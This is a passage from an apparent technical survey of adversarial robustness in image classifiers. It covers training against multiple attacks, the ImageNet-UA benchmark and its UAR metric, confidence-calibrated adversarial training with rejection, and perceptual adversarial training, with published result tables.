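A classifier can resist this attack by ignoring all N positions and adding up the remaining weak features, but an L∞ attacker can flip those. A classifier that relies on x₀ resists the L∞ attacker, but the spatial attacker can hide x₀ among the weak features. Once it is hidden, its sign has little effect on the overall distribution of the input. The attacker can therefore make the input look almost as if x₀ had come from the other class, and the earlier argument applies with a small error. For any classifier,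 the average of the two error rates is at least

1/2 − O(1/√N)

where the last term shrinks as the attacker has more positions to choose from. With α at 2, at least 200 weak features and N at 49, one classifier has an error rate below 10 per cent under the L∞ attack and a different one has an error rate below 10 per cent under the spatial attack. By a numerical estimate, any single classifier has an average error rate of at least about 42.5 per cent.

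The result depends on the sizes of the attacks. The L∞ limit of 2η is just enough to make the weak features look like those of the other class. For a limit of 1.5η and an L1 budget of 3, Tramèr and Boneh construct a non-linear classifier that classifies at least 65 per cent of inputs correctly under either attack. Photographs also do not have a single strong feature alongside independent weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh accept that such simple distributions may not show what is inevitable in practice. They suspect that image classifiers rely on superficial patterns that share some properties with the weak features, but the theorems do not test this.

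### Training on several attacks at once

If a developer knows which attacks to expect, the obvious response is to train on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two objectives for this. Let Aᵢ(x) be the altered image that attack i produces, with n attacks in total:

MAX: minimise E [ max L(θ, Aᵢ(x), y), over all attacks i ]

AVG: minimise E [ (1/n) · Σ L(θ, Aᵢ(x), y), over all attacks i ]

If three attacks on an image produce losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.3, MAX trains only on the third altered image, while AVG trains on all three, with an average loss of 1.0. MAX corresponds to union accuracy, where the attacker picks the worst attack for each image. AVG corresponds to the average of the accuracies against each attack. Both methods run every attack at every training step, so computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks. A developer could instead fine-tune the model each time a new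 attack appears.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for an L∞ radius of 4/255 and an L1 radius of 2000/255, as percentages of 1,000 test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ attack | L1 attacks | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L1 only | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| AVG | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| MAX | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Training on L1 attacks gave considerable robustness to L∞ attacks, but training on L∞ attacks gave little robustness to L1 attacks. MAX had the best union accuracy, about five points below the 66.2 per cent that would be possible if one network could match the L1-trained and L∞-trained networks, each on its own attack type.

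For L∞ changes combined with shifts and rotations, a network trained only on L∞ attacks had a union accuracy of 8.7 per cent, and one trained only on shifts and rotations had zero. MAX training raised union accuracy to 65.7 per cent, compared with the L∞ specialist's 71.0 per cent under L∞ attacks alone. The conflict on photographs is therefore much milder than in the statistical model. The MAX and AVG networks classified every attacked training image correctly, so their errors came from failing to generalise to new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised more because they could not learn features robust to both attacks.

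### False robustness to other norms on MNIST

Training on several Lp attacks worked much less well on MNIST, even though it is the simpler dataset. The specialist networks were 91.1 per cent accurate under L∞ attacks, 78.5 per cent under L1 and 71.8 per cent under L2. The MAX network had a union accuracy of only 52.4 per cent under all three.

Part of the cause was gradient masking. The L∞ specialist, which had the same architecture and training method as the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, scored 78.1 per cent under L2-limited PGD. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's output labels and not its gradients, reduced this to 14.0 per cent. Gradient masking may therefore explain most of the good L2 result that Mądry and colleagues had measured with PGD.

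Tramèr and Boneh found the explanation in the network's first layer, which had learned filters that ignore pixel values below about 0.3, the L∞ radius used in training. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, with a value of 0, and an L∞ attacker cannot raise them above the threshold. An L2 attacker can raise a few pixels to 0.8, which would change the output, but the gradient through these filters is zero until a pixel crosses the threshold, so PGD cannot determine which pixels to raise. The MAX and AVG networks learned similar filters. This lowered their training loss on L1 and L2 attacks without making them robust, because the training attacks also relied on gradients.

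A model that does not mask gradients under its training attack can still mask them under an unseen one, so a tester who adds a new threat model needs to repeat the checks for gradient masking with an attack that does not use gradients.

### Mixtures of known attacks

An attacker can also combine two attacks that the developer prepared for separately. In the mixed attack of Tramèr and Boneh, the attacker divides a single budget between them. For example, the attacker might rotate an image by up to 15 degrees instead of 30 and then add L∞ changes of up to half the usual size.

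For a linear classifier, mixing two Lp attacks is provably no stronger than choosing the better one for each image, while mixing L∞ changes with spatial ones can be stronger. Networks trained with MAX behaved roughly the same way. On CIFAR-10, mixing L∞ and L1 changes lowered accuracy from 61.1 to 58.0 per cent. Mixing L∞ changes with shifts and rotations lowered it from 65.7 to 56.0 per cent, and on MNIST from 83.8 to 62.6 per cent. The mixed attack is unseen even though the network was trained on both components, so high union accuracy on a list of attacks does not guarantee robustness to combinations of them.

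### The ImageNet-UA attacks

Training against more attacks also leaves fewer unseen attacks for testing. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun et al., 2019) proposed reserving a fixed set of attacks for testing. Its benchmark, ImageNet-UA, allows developers to train against L∞ and L2 attacks and tests the model against six others. Three are the L1, elastic and JPEG attacks from the earlier study, and the other three are Fog, Snow and Gabor. Fog covers the image with a fog-like pattern and optimises the parameters that generate it. Snow adds snowflakes at random places and optimises their brightness and direction. Gabor overlays striped noise and optimises properties such as the direction of the stripes.

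All six attacks follow the gradient of the model under attack. Random fog or snow barely affected classifiers, but the optimised versions caused confident mistakes. The optimised snowflakes were fainter than the random ones, so the attack did not work simply by hiding more of the picture.

The set's six attacks are only a few of those possible, so a high score shows that a defence generalises to these six but doesn't guarantee robustness to others. The six include weather effects and distortions absent from ordinary Lp tests. MultiRobustBench, a later benchmark, covers a different range of attacks.

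### How UAR and mUAR work

The benchmark scores a model against each attack with UAR, or Unforeseen Attack Robustness, which OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) announced in August 2019. UAR compares the model with networks trained specifically against that attack. For an attack A at six sizes ε₁ to ε₆,

UAR(A) = 100 × [ Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆) ] / [ ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆) ]

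Acc is the accuracy of the model being tested. ATA, or adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy that adversarial training against A achieved at that size. Kang and colleagues published the ATA values, so the developer does not need to train the reference networks.

Suppose a model's six accuracies against an attack are 80, 70, 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent, which sum to 250, and the reference accuracies sum to 360. The model's UAR is 100 × 250/360 = 69.4. Its average accuracy is only 41.7 per cent, but models trained against that attack average just 60 per cent, so it reaches about 69 per cent of their average accuracy.

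Dividing one sum by the other keeps very strong attacks from distorting the score. At the largest JPEG size, the reference accuracy is only 1.1 per cent, so a model with 2.2 per cent accuracy would score 200 per cent of the reference. That could distort an average of the six ratios. In the UAR formula, the extra 1.1 points barely matter because the six JPEG reference accuracies sum to 356.2.

Kang and colleagues chose the six sizes so that the reference accuracies fall in roughly the same way for every attack. For Gabor noise, they tested ten sizes between 6.25 and 3,200 and kept the six whose reference accuracies best matched those for L∞ attacks. The sizes also need to span a wide range. In one of their tests, a network trained on large L2 changes seemed to resist small elastic distortions but failed on large ones.

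The overall score, mUAR, is the mean of the UAR scores for the six attacks. It is closer to the AVG objective than to union accuracy, so it can hide poor robustness to the worst-case attack, as the average score did in the 2017 contest. A model with a UAR of 90 on three attacks and 10 on the other three has an mUAR of 50, the same as a model that scores 50 on all six. The test attacks are also targeted, which makes them easier to resist than untargeted ones.

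### The 48-model experiment

In the 2019 version of the benchmark, Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100 against eight attacks (the six test attacks plus L∞ and L2). The networks trained on test attacks served as references. The table shows some of the networks trained on L∞ or L2 attacks. Clean accuracy is a percentage, and the other columns are UAR or mUAR scores.

| Training attack and size | Clean accuracy | UAR, L∞ | UAR, L2 | mUAR |
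|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| L∞, 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

L∞ training at size 4 tripled mUAR, from 14.0 to 42.3, so a substantial part of the robustness carried over to unseen attacks. Beyond size 8, gains in L∞ robustness came with losses in robustness to the other attacks. At size 32, mUAR fell to 31.8, while the L∞ score was still 88.1. A developer who chose among these networks by L∞ robustness would pick the one trained at size 16, although the one trained at size 4 has a higher mUAR and much better clean accuracy.

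Lower clean accuracy does not explain the fall in mUAR. The network trained on L2 changes of size 4,800 had even lower clean accuracy than the one trained on L∞ changes of size 32, but its mUAR was 50.5. Kang and colleagues conclude that strong L∞ training fits the network too closely to L∞ distortions.

L2 training gave more robustness than L∞ training for the same loss of clean accuracy. At size 1,200, it gave higher clean accuracy and mUAR than L∞ training at size 8. L2 training substantially improved robustness to every test attack except Fog. It may have done better than L∞ training because it covers a wider range of changes. Each image has 150,528 pixel values, so an L2 limit of 2,400 includes every L∞ change of size 4, as well as large changes to small areas. This might help against attacks such as Snow, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

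The best mUAR in the table is far below the UAR scores of networks tested on the attack they were trained on, which were above 80 and often above 90. The experiment covered only adversarial training, so it does not show whether robustness from TRADES or the smoothness penalties would transfer better to other attacks.

### Joint training and training without attacks

Kang and colleagues also tried the MAX objective. Joint training on L∞ and L2 attacks took twice the computation of L2 training but raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9.

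Adding L∞ attacks to training on another type of attack could reduce robustness to that other type. A network trained on elastic attacks of size 8 had a UAR of 91 on elastic attacks, but adding L∞ attacks of size 16 to its training reduced this to 43. Its L∞ score rose from 31 to 69, which is consistent with a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. A trade-off cannot explain the result for L1 attacks, where joint training lowered both scores. Training on L1 attacks of size 306,000 gave scores of 87 on L1 and 59 on L∞, and adding L∞ attacks of size 8 reduced these to 62 and 44. The joint training may have failed to find a good solution.

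Some methods improved mUAR without any adversarial examples. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image changes, raised the score of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved clean accuracy. Training on about a billion extra images raised the score of another architecture from 13.4 to 19.0. These networks were trained on the full ImageNet, so their scores are not directly comparable with those in the table. The gains also varied by attack. AugMix raised the UAR for Snow from 11.9 to 24.7 but left the UAR for JPEG at 1.8.

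### The later revision

The 2019 version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* introduced four new attacks. A later revision, led by Kaufmann, introduced eighteen outside the Lp family. All the UAR and mUAR figures above come from the 2019 version and are not directly comparable with scores from the revision, because the attacks differ.

In 2019, Kang and colleagues concluded that existing defences provided little robustness to unseen attacks, but *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*, which describes the revised and enlarged benchmark, reports a wide range of techniques that can improve this robustness. An improvement on the new attacks is consistent with the 2019 results, in which L2 training more than tripled mUAR but still left it far below the specialists' scores.

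### Unseen adversarial patches

Transfer can also fail between two attacks of the same general type. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) studied detectors for adversarial patches, which are small printed images, such as stickers, that an attacker places in a scene to mislead a model. A pretrained network extracted features from each image, and a simple classifier used them to label the image clean or patched.

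Each detector was trained on only one of ten patch designs. With a vision transformer and a linear classifier, average accuracy on images from the COCO dataset was about 97 per cent when the test patch had the same design as the training patch, and 79.9 per cent on the other nine designs. Average accuracy on unseen designs ranged from 73 to 86 per cent, depending on the training patch. The best method for familiar patches was a VGG16 network with an AdaBoost classifier, which reached 99.3 per cent on COCO. AdaBoost lost far more accuracy on unseen patches, so a developer who tested only familiar ones would have chosen the wrong detector.

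Training with random noise did not help the detector with unseen patches and unseen noise. Kumar and Agarwal report that accuracy fell from 85.26 to 79.81 per cent in this experiment. However, their detector trained without noise scored almost the same, with 85 per cent on unseen patches and 80 per cent when the test images also contained unseen noise. The noise in the test images may therefore have caused the fall, in which case training with noise made almost no difference. Common image augmentations also made little difference, with accuracies between 78 and 81 per cent on the same combined test.

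These figures probably overstate how well the detectors would resist an adaptive attacker, who would design a patch both to fool the classifier and to avoid detection. The patches tested came from an earlier collection, whose creators had optimised them only to fool three image classifiers.

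## Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Kumar and Agarwal's patch detectors learned to recognise one kind of patch and lost accuracy on others. A classifier can instead refuse to label an input when its confidence (its highest class probability) is low. It then doesn't need to recognise the attack, but ordinary networks often give adversarial examples high confidence. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (CCAT), Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) therefore trained a network to become less confident as an image moves away from a training image, and rejected inputs below a confidence threshold.

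Adversarial training requires high confidence in the correct class everywhere within the training radius. Stutz and colleagues suspect this is why its robustness often ends just outside that radius, since a network cannot sensibly extend a confident prediction into the regions between classes. If the network instead learns to extend a uniform prediction, which gives every class the same probability, it will also reject inputs with larger changes or changes limited in other norms.

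### The training target

Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their usual labels. The other half consists of attacked images, for which the target is a mixture of the correct label and the uniform distribution over K classes:

target = λ(δ) · (correct label) + (1 − λ(δ)) · (1/K for every class)

λ(δ) = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ

Here δ is the change to the image, ε is the training radius and ρ controls how quickly λ, the weight on the label, falls. Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10. At half the training radius, λ is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. With ten classes, the target probability is 0.101 for the correct class and 0.0999 for each of the others. Even at a tenth of the radius, the target for the correct class is only 0.41. The loss is still cross-entropy, so the method changes only the target and the training attack.

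The target in CCAT resembles the one used in label smoothing, a regulariser that moves a fixed share of the target probability to the other classes. In CCAT, that share depends on the size of the perturbation.

Stutz and colleagues also prove that CCAT can avoid losing clean accuracy. Suppose that 30 per cent of the data are at one point and 70 per cent at another, exactly ε away, with a different label. Adversarial training uses both labels as targets at both points, so the best classifier under its loss predicts the more common label at each and has a clean error of 30 per cent. CCAT uses a uniform target at distance ε, and its best classifier gets both points right. The proof covers only clean error, because an attacker can still move an input from one point to the other, where the model confidently predicts the other label.

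### Robust error with a confidence threshold

The developer sets the confidence threshold using only clean images. Stutz and colleagues held out 1,000 test images and chose a threshold that rejected at most 1 per cent of those the model classified correctly. The CCAT threshold was about 0.6 on SVHN and 0.85 on MNIST. They also tried rejecting up to 5 per cent, but judged the gain in robustness too small to justify rejecting more clean images.

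They then measured robust error only among images that pass the threshold:

thresholded robust error = (images with an accepted error) / (images that the model accepts)

An image counts in either total if its clean or its attacked version qualifies. Suppose a model correctly classifies and accepts 90 of 100 clean images. It misclassifies and rejects the other ten, both before and after the attack. The attack makes the model misclassify 85 of the 90, but only 27 of these wrong predictions pass the threshold. The thresholded robust error is 27/90, or 30 per cent, while the ordinary robust error is 95 per cent.

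Under the main attack on CIFAR-10, CCAT had a robust error of 63.0 per cent with the threshold and 95.0 per cent without it, compared with 60.9 and 61.3 per cent for adversarial training. CCAT therefore has almost no robustness if it must answer every input, and its accuracy with rejection is not comparable with the AutoAttack figures for TRADES or LLR. If a model rejected every attacked image, its only robust errors would be the mistakes it already makes on clean images, even though the attacker could always stop it from answering. For this reason, *Learning to Verify* (2026) describes judging such models on both the quality of their predictions and the share of inputs they answer.

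Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a relation that allows a rough comparison between models that can reject inputs and models that can't. Suppose a model labels a clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of it. A second classifier can use this model to label every input within ε/2 of the image correctly, without rejecting any. If the model rejects an input, the second classifier searches within ε/2 of that input for one the model accepts, and copies its label. Such an input always exists, because the clean image is within ε/2 and the model accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε of the clean image, so its label is correct.

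This search is impractical for a deep network, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr also proved the converse, so accuracy with rejection at ε should be compared with ordinary robust accuracy at ε/2. By this test, the results claimed for 12 of 14 published detectors, not including CCAT, implied far better classifiers than any then known. Most of their developers had not tested them with adaptive attacks.

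### Attacks that maximise confidence

Standard PGD lowers the probability of the correct class. Against CCAT, this usually produces a nearly uniform prediction, which the model rejects. On MNIST, such an attack gave CCAT a robust error of 100 per cent without the rejection threshold and 0.2 per cent with it.

Stutz and colleagues therefore made the attacker maximise the confidence of the most probable wrong class:

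maximise over δ: max f_k(x + δ), over all classes k other than y

They used this attack in both training and testing. It includes backtracking, which undoes any step that fails to raise the objective and then reduces the step size. On SVHN, starting from the clean image, the attack produced a thresholded robust error of 5.0 per cent after 200 steps and 22.8 per cent after 1,000. From a random start, it reached only 5.2 per cent even after 2,000 steps.

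For the final results, Stutz and colleagues ran up to seven attacks per threat model, several of them black-box, and kept the most confident adversarial example for each image. This raised CCAT's error on SVHN from 23.6 per cent, for the strongest single run, to 39.1 per cent. For adversarial training, error rose from 52.1 to 56.0 per cent. They conclude that CCAT is harder to attack. But the results depend heavily on the starting point and number of steps, so a better search might find more errors.

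### Results on unseen attacks

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for CCAT, adversarial training with the same mix of clean and attacked images, and a published TRADES network. L∞ attacks with a radius of 0.03 were the only attacks used to train the three models, and each model had its own rejection threshold. The L0 attack limits how many pixel values can change, and the frame attack can change a three-pixel border freely. The first three columns give thresholded robust error in per cent, and the last three leave out errors the models already make on clean images.

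| Attack | CCAT | Adv. training | TRADES | CCAT, attack only | Adv. training, attack only | TRADES, attack only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.03 (training attack) | 68.4 | 62.7 | 43.5 | 59.9 | 47.6 | 28.9 |
| L∞, 0.06 | 92.4 | 93.7 | 81.0 | 83.9 | 78.6 | 66.4 |
| L2, 2 | 52.2 | 98.4 | 70.9 | 43.7 | 83.3 | 56.3 |
| L1, 24 | 58.8 | 98.4 | 96.9 | 50.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| L0, 10 | 23.0 | 74.4 | 36.9 | 14.4 | 59.3 | 22.3 |
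| Frame | 66.1 | 78.7 | 72.1 | 57.4 | 63.6 | 57.5 |

CCAT did much better than adversarial training on L2, L1 and L0 attacks. It also beat TRADES on all three, although the TRADES network had about ten times as many weights. On adversarial frames, CCAT's lead over TRADES comes almost entirely from its lower error on clean images.

CCAT's low confidence did not extend far enough to stop larger L∞ attacks. At twice the training radius, its error was 92.4 per cent, and with errors on clean images excluded, it did worse than both adversarial training and TRADES. When the attacker could choose the best unseen attack for each image, CCAT's error was 94.8 per cent. Without the larger L∞ attack, it fell to 77.6 per cent, compared with 99.2 per cent for adversarial training and 97.3 per cent for TRADES.

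The gains were larger on simpler datasets. CCAT's error under the worst unseen attack for each image was 61.1 per cent on SVHN and 23.9 per cent on MNIST, while adversarial training failed on almost every image. Increasing the L∞ radius from 0.3 to 0.4 on MNIST raised CCAT's error only from 7.4 to 11.9 per cent, but raised that of TRADES from 4.0 to 99.9 per cent.

Tramèr's relation suggests that the CIFAR-10 result for L2 attacks is plausible. CCAT's 47.8 per cent accuracy at a radius of 2 corresponds roughly to an ordinary classifier with the same accuracy at a radius of 1. The best classifier Tramèr considered reached 66 per cent at a radius of about 0.85 and 36 per cent at 1.35, so the CCAT figure does not imply a breakthrough.

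Stutz and colleagues also tested images of random noise that an attacker had altered to raise the model's confidence. CCAT rejected all of them. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training accepted 75.0 per cent and TRADES accepted 76.2 per cent. On photographs with ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise, CCAT's error among accepted images was 8.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent for adversarial training and 15.0 per cent for TRADES. For some types of noise, CCAT had zero error because it rejected every image. Stutz and colleagues did not test StAdv or ReColor.

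### Stronger attacks on CCAT

CCAT has no guarantee outside the tested attacks, since nothing in its training loss directly limits confidence beyond the training ball. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) bypassed ten earlier detection methods with new attacks, and *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) still warns that detectors often fail once the attacker knows how they work. Stutz and colleagues tested CCAT with adaptive attacks, but they designed both the defence and its main test.

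*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) retrained CCAT with its original settings and used a stronger attack. The attack maximises the probability of each wrong class in turn, then keeps the most confident result. The original attack targets whichever wrong class is most probable at each step, so it may miss a better target. The table gives robust error in per cent. The other two methods also had a confidence threshold, and rejecting an attacked image did not count as an error.

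| Dataset and L∞ radius | CCAT | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 (training radius) | 16.8 | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 24.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SVHN, 8/255 (training radius) | 54.7 | 53.9 | 47.1 |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 94.5 | 88.2 | 87.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (training radius) | 72.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 91.2 | 89.5 | 84.9 |

CCAT kept its advantage at the larger radius on MNIST but lost it on SVHN, where Chen and colleagues measured an error of 94.5 per cent. Stutz and colleagues had measured 53.1 per cent at almost the same radius. Chen and colleagues count rejected clean images as errors, but their threshold rejects only about 5 per cent of the clean images that the model classifies correctly, so this cannot explain most of the difference. They attribute CCAT's weaker results to their stronger attack.

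Their unseen attacks were only L∞ attacks with a larger radius, so the results do not directly refute CCAT's gains against L2, L1 and L0 attacks. But Stutz and colleagues measured those gains mainly with the same confidence-maximising objective, and a stronger search might reduce them too.

### The cost of rejecting inputs

An attacker can also cause harm by making the model reject an input. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and needs a person to intervene. For 99.3 per cent of MNIST test images, they found a change of at most 0.02 that made CCAT reject the image. This follows from the training target, because at a change of 0.02, a fifteenth of the training radius, the target confidence is only 0.55, well below the MNIST threshold of 0.85 that Stutz and colleagues reported.

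Chen and colleagues propose a different rejection rule for networks trained with adversarial training or TRADES. The model rejects an input if a short PGD search finds a nearby point that the network would label differently. With a TRADES network on CIFAR-10, robust error was 42.9 per cent at a radius of 8/255 and 78.1 per cent at 16/255. When they also counted rejections of inputs changed by up to a tenth of the radius as errors, the error at 8/255 stayed the same, while CCAT's rose to 100 per cent.

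Later work has also added rejection to networks that already have some robustness. In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), adding a detector to an adversarially trained classifier raised robust accuracy from 55.88 to 83.08 per cent under the paper's own adaptive attack. The higher figure counts detected attacks as successes for the defence, so it has the same comparison problem as CCAT's results.

*JevBreak* (2026) tested a confidence threshold of 0.85 on seven decision systems, none described as using CCAT. On four, attackers could change at most 4.9 per cent of confident decisions without triggering a review. On another, GLiNER2.5, they could change nearly 90 per cent, because the system gave the attacker's answer a confidence of 0.99. Across the systems, between 66 and 91 per cent of the confident decisions targeted by failed attacks still fell below the threshold, which could overwhelm reviewers.

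## Perceptual adversarial training

CCAT withstood some unseen attacks by rejecting the altered images instead of labelling them. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) produces a model that labels every image, and is meant to protect against more attacks by training on a wider set of changes. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) proposed training against all changes that a person would not notice. This set would include small Lp changes, slightly bent shapes and slight colour shifts, without the developer having to list them.

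Laidlaw and colleagues used a distance computed by a neural network to approximate what people notice, because no formula describes this exactly and asking people during training would take far too long. Their neural perceptual threat model contains every image within a chosen distance of the original.

### The LPIPS distance

The distance is LPIPS, or Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, which Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). It compares two images by the activations they produce inside an image classifier. Each layer of the classifier outputs a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each position. Laidlaw and colleagues compute the distance as follows:

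1. Run both images through the network and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each position, scale the list of numbers to length 1.
3. Divide each layer's values by √(wh), where w and h are the width and height of its grid, so that layers with large grids do not dominate.
4. Join all the values for an image x into one vector, φ(x), and take the Euclidean distance between the two vectors.

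d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Suppose the network has one layer with a 4 × 4 grid and two activations at each position. If a position changes from (3, 4) to (4, 3), its scaled values change from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), a squared difference of 0.08. The distance is 0.28 if all 16 positions change this way and 0.07 if only one does. If every activation doubles, the distance is zero, because the scaling removes the difference.

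The classifier that computes the distance can be a separate network, such as AlexNet, an early image classifier, or the network being trained. Laidlaw and colleagues call the second option self-bounded PAT. The distance then changes as the network learns, so a limit of 0.5 allows different image changes at different points in training.

### Attacks within an LPIPS limit

Laidlaw and colleagues designed two attacks for this threat model. Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) adapts PGD. At each step it looks for the change δ that most raises the attacker's objective L without moving the activations by more than η:

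maximise over δ: δ · ∇L, subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η

J is the matrix of derivatives of φ with respect to the pixels. The best step points along (JᵀJ)⁻¹∇L. Suppose two pixels affect L equally, but the activations move by twice any change to the first pixel and by half any change to the second. The best step then changes the second pixel 16 times as much as the first. Computing the inverse exactly would take too long for a real network, so PPGD approximates the step with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method. It then uses an approximate projection to move any image outside the limit back inside.

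The second attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), replaces the strict limit with a penalty:

maximise over x′: margin(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The margin is again the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, and the penalty is zero within the limit ε. With a limit of 0.5, a distance of 0.7 and a λ of 10, the penalty is 2, so exceeding the limit helps the attack only if it raises the margin by more than 2. LPA starts with λ at 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever the result is outside the limit, for up to five rounds. It then projects the image back within the limit if necessary.

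Five rounds would make training too slow, so PAT uses a faster version called Fast-LPA. It raises λ from 1 to 10 during a single run and skips the projection, so some training images exceed the limit. With ten steps, self-bounded Fast-LPA takes 21 forward and 11 backward passes through the network, compared with ten of each for PGD.

PAT then minimises cross-entropy on the attacked images, as in ordinary adversarial training. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked only the images that the network currently classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, this restriction raised the clean accuracy of self-bounded PAT from 74.5 to 82.4 per cent but lowered union accuracy from 26.8 to 21.9 per cent.

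### What people noticed

To test whether LPIPS matches human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online participants pairs of images, each made up of an ImageNet-100 photograph and an adversarial version of it. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the other image for a second. They then said whether the two were the same. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three sizes each. When the two images were identical, participants still called them different 4.1 per cent of the time.

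An attack's average LPIPS distance correlated closely with the share of participants who noticed it (0.94 when AlexNet computed the distance). L2 distance did worse than LPIPS even when the LPIPS network was untrained. But the correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so LPIPS may be less reliable for an individual image.

Participants also often noticed some of the attacks. At the medium sizes, which Laidlaw and colleagues later used to test classifiers, participants noticed 11 per cent of L∞ changes, 12 per cent of L2 changes and 17 per cent of StAdv changes, but 42 per cent of ReColor changes. They noticed LPA 27 per cent of the time at an LPIPS limit of 0.5 and 45 per cent at a limit of 1.

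### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100

The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The L∞ and L2 attacks use AutoAttack, with radii of 8/255 and 1 respectively. Union accuracy covers the L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColor attacks. LPA has a limit of 0.5, measured with AlexNet.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColor | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
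| TRADES, L∞ | 84.9 | 52.5 | 23.3 | 9.2 | 60.6 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| All four attacks, average loss | 86.8 | 39.9 | 39.6 | 20.3 | 64.8 | 14.7 | 1.1 |
| All four attacks, maximum loss | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

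The TRADES network keeps more than half its accuracy under the attack it was trained on but classifies only 9.2 per cent of images correctly under StAdv. PAT does far better on StAdv, although it never trains on that attack specifically. The trade-off is lower L∞ accuracy, about 20 points below that of ordinary L∞ training.

PAT's lead over training on all four attacks is smaller. Self-bounded PAT has about the same union accuracy as the maximum-loss method, with slightly lower clean accuracy. The AlexNet version gains 6.4 points of union accuracy but loses 12.4 points of clean accuracy. PAT needs only about a quarter of the training time because it runs one attack instead of four.

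Laidlaw and colleagues also tested manifold regularisation, a penalty that needs no adversarial examples. Their network had a union accuracy of 21.2 per cent and a clean accuracy of 72.1 per cent. It scored 36.8 per cent under the L∞ attacks in AutoAttack, whereas the robustness of the manifold-regularised network in the *LAFEAT* comparison collapsed.

On ImageNet-100 they added the JPEG attack and used the medium sizes from the human study. Training on all the attacks together would have taken too long, so they trained the network in the third row on one randomly chosen attack at each step.

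| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColor | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| One attack at random | 78.6 | 38.3 | 26.4 | 61.3 | 1.4 | 32.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

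L2 training transfers better than L∞ training, as Kang and colleagues had also found. PAT with AlexNet roughly matches L2 training on clean images and on the L∞, L2 and JPEG attacks, and it is clearly better on StAdv and ReColor. Both methods have lower clean accuracy than L∞ training.

On CIFAR-10, PAT beat networks trained specifically on StAdv or ReColor on those same attacks. The StAdv specialist scored 53.9 per cent on StAdv, compared with 64.5 per cent for PAT with AlexNet. However, when Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the size of the specialist's training attack, its score rose to 76.1 per cent, and ReColor showed the same pattern. PAT probably won at first because it had trained on larger changes. On ImageNet-100, the specialists did better than PAT on their own attacks without this doubling.

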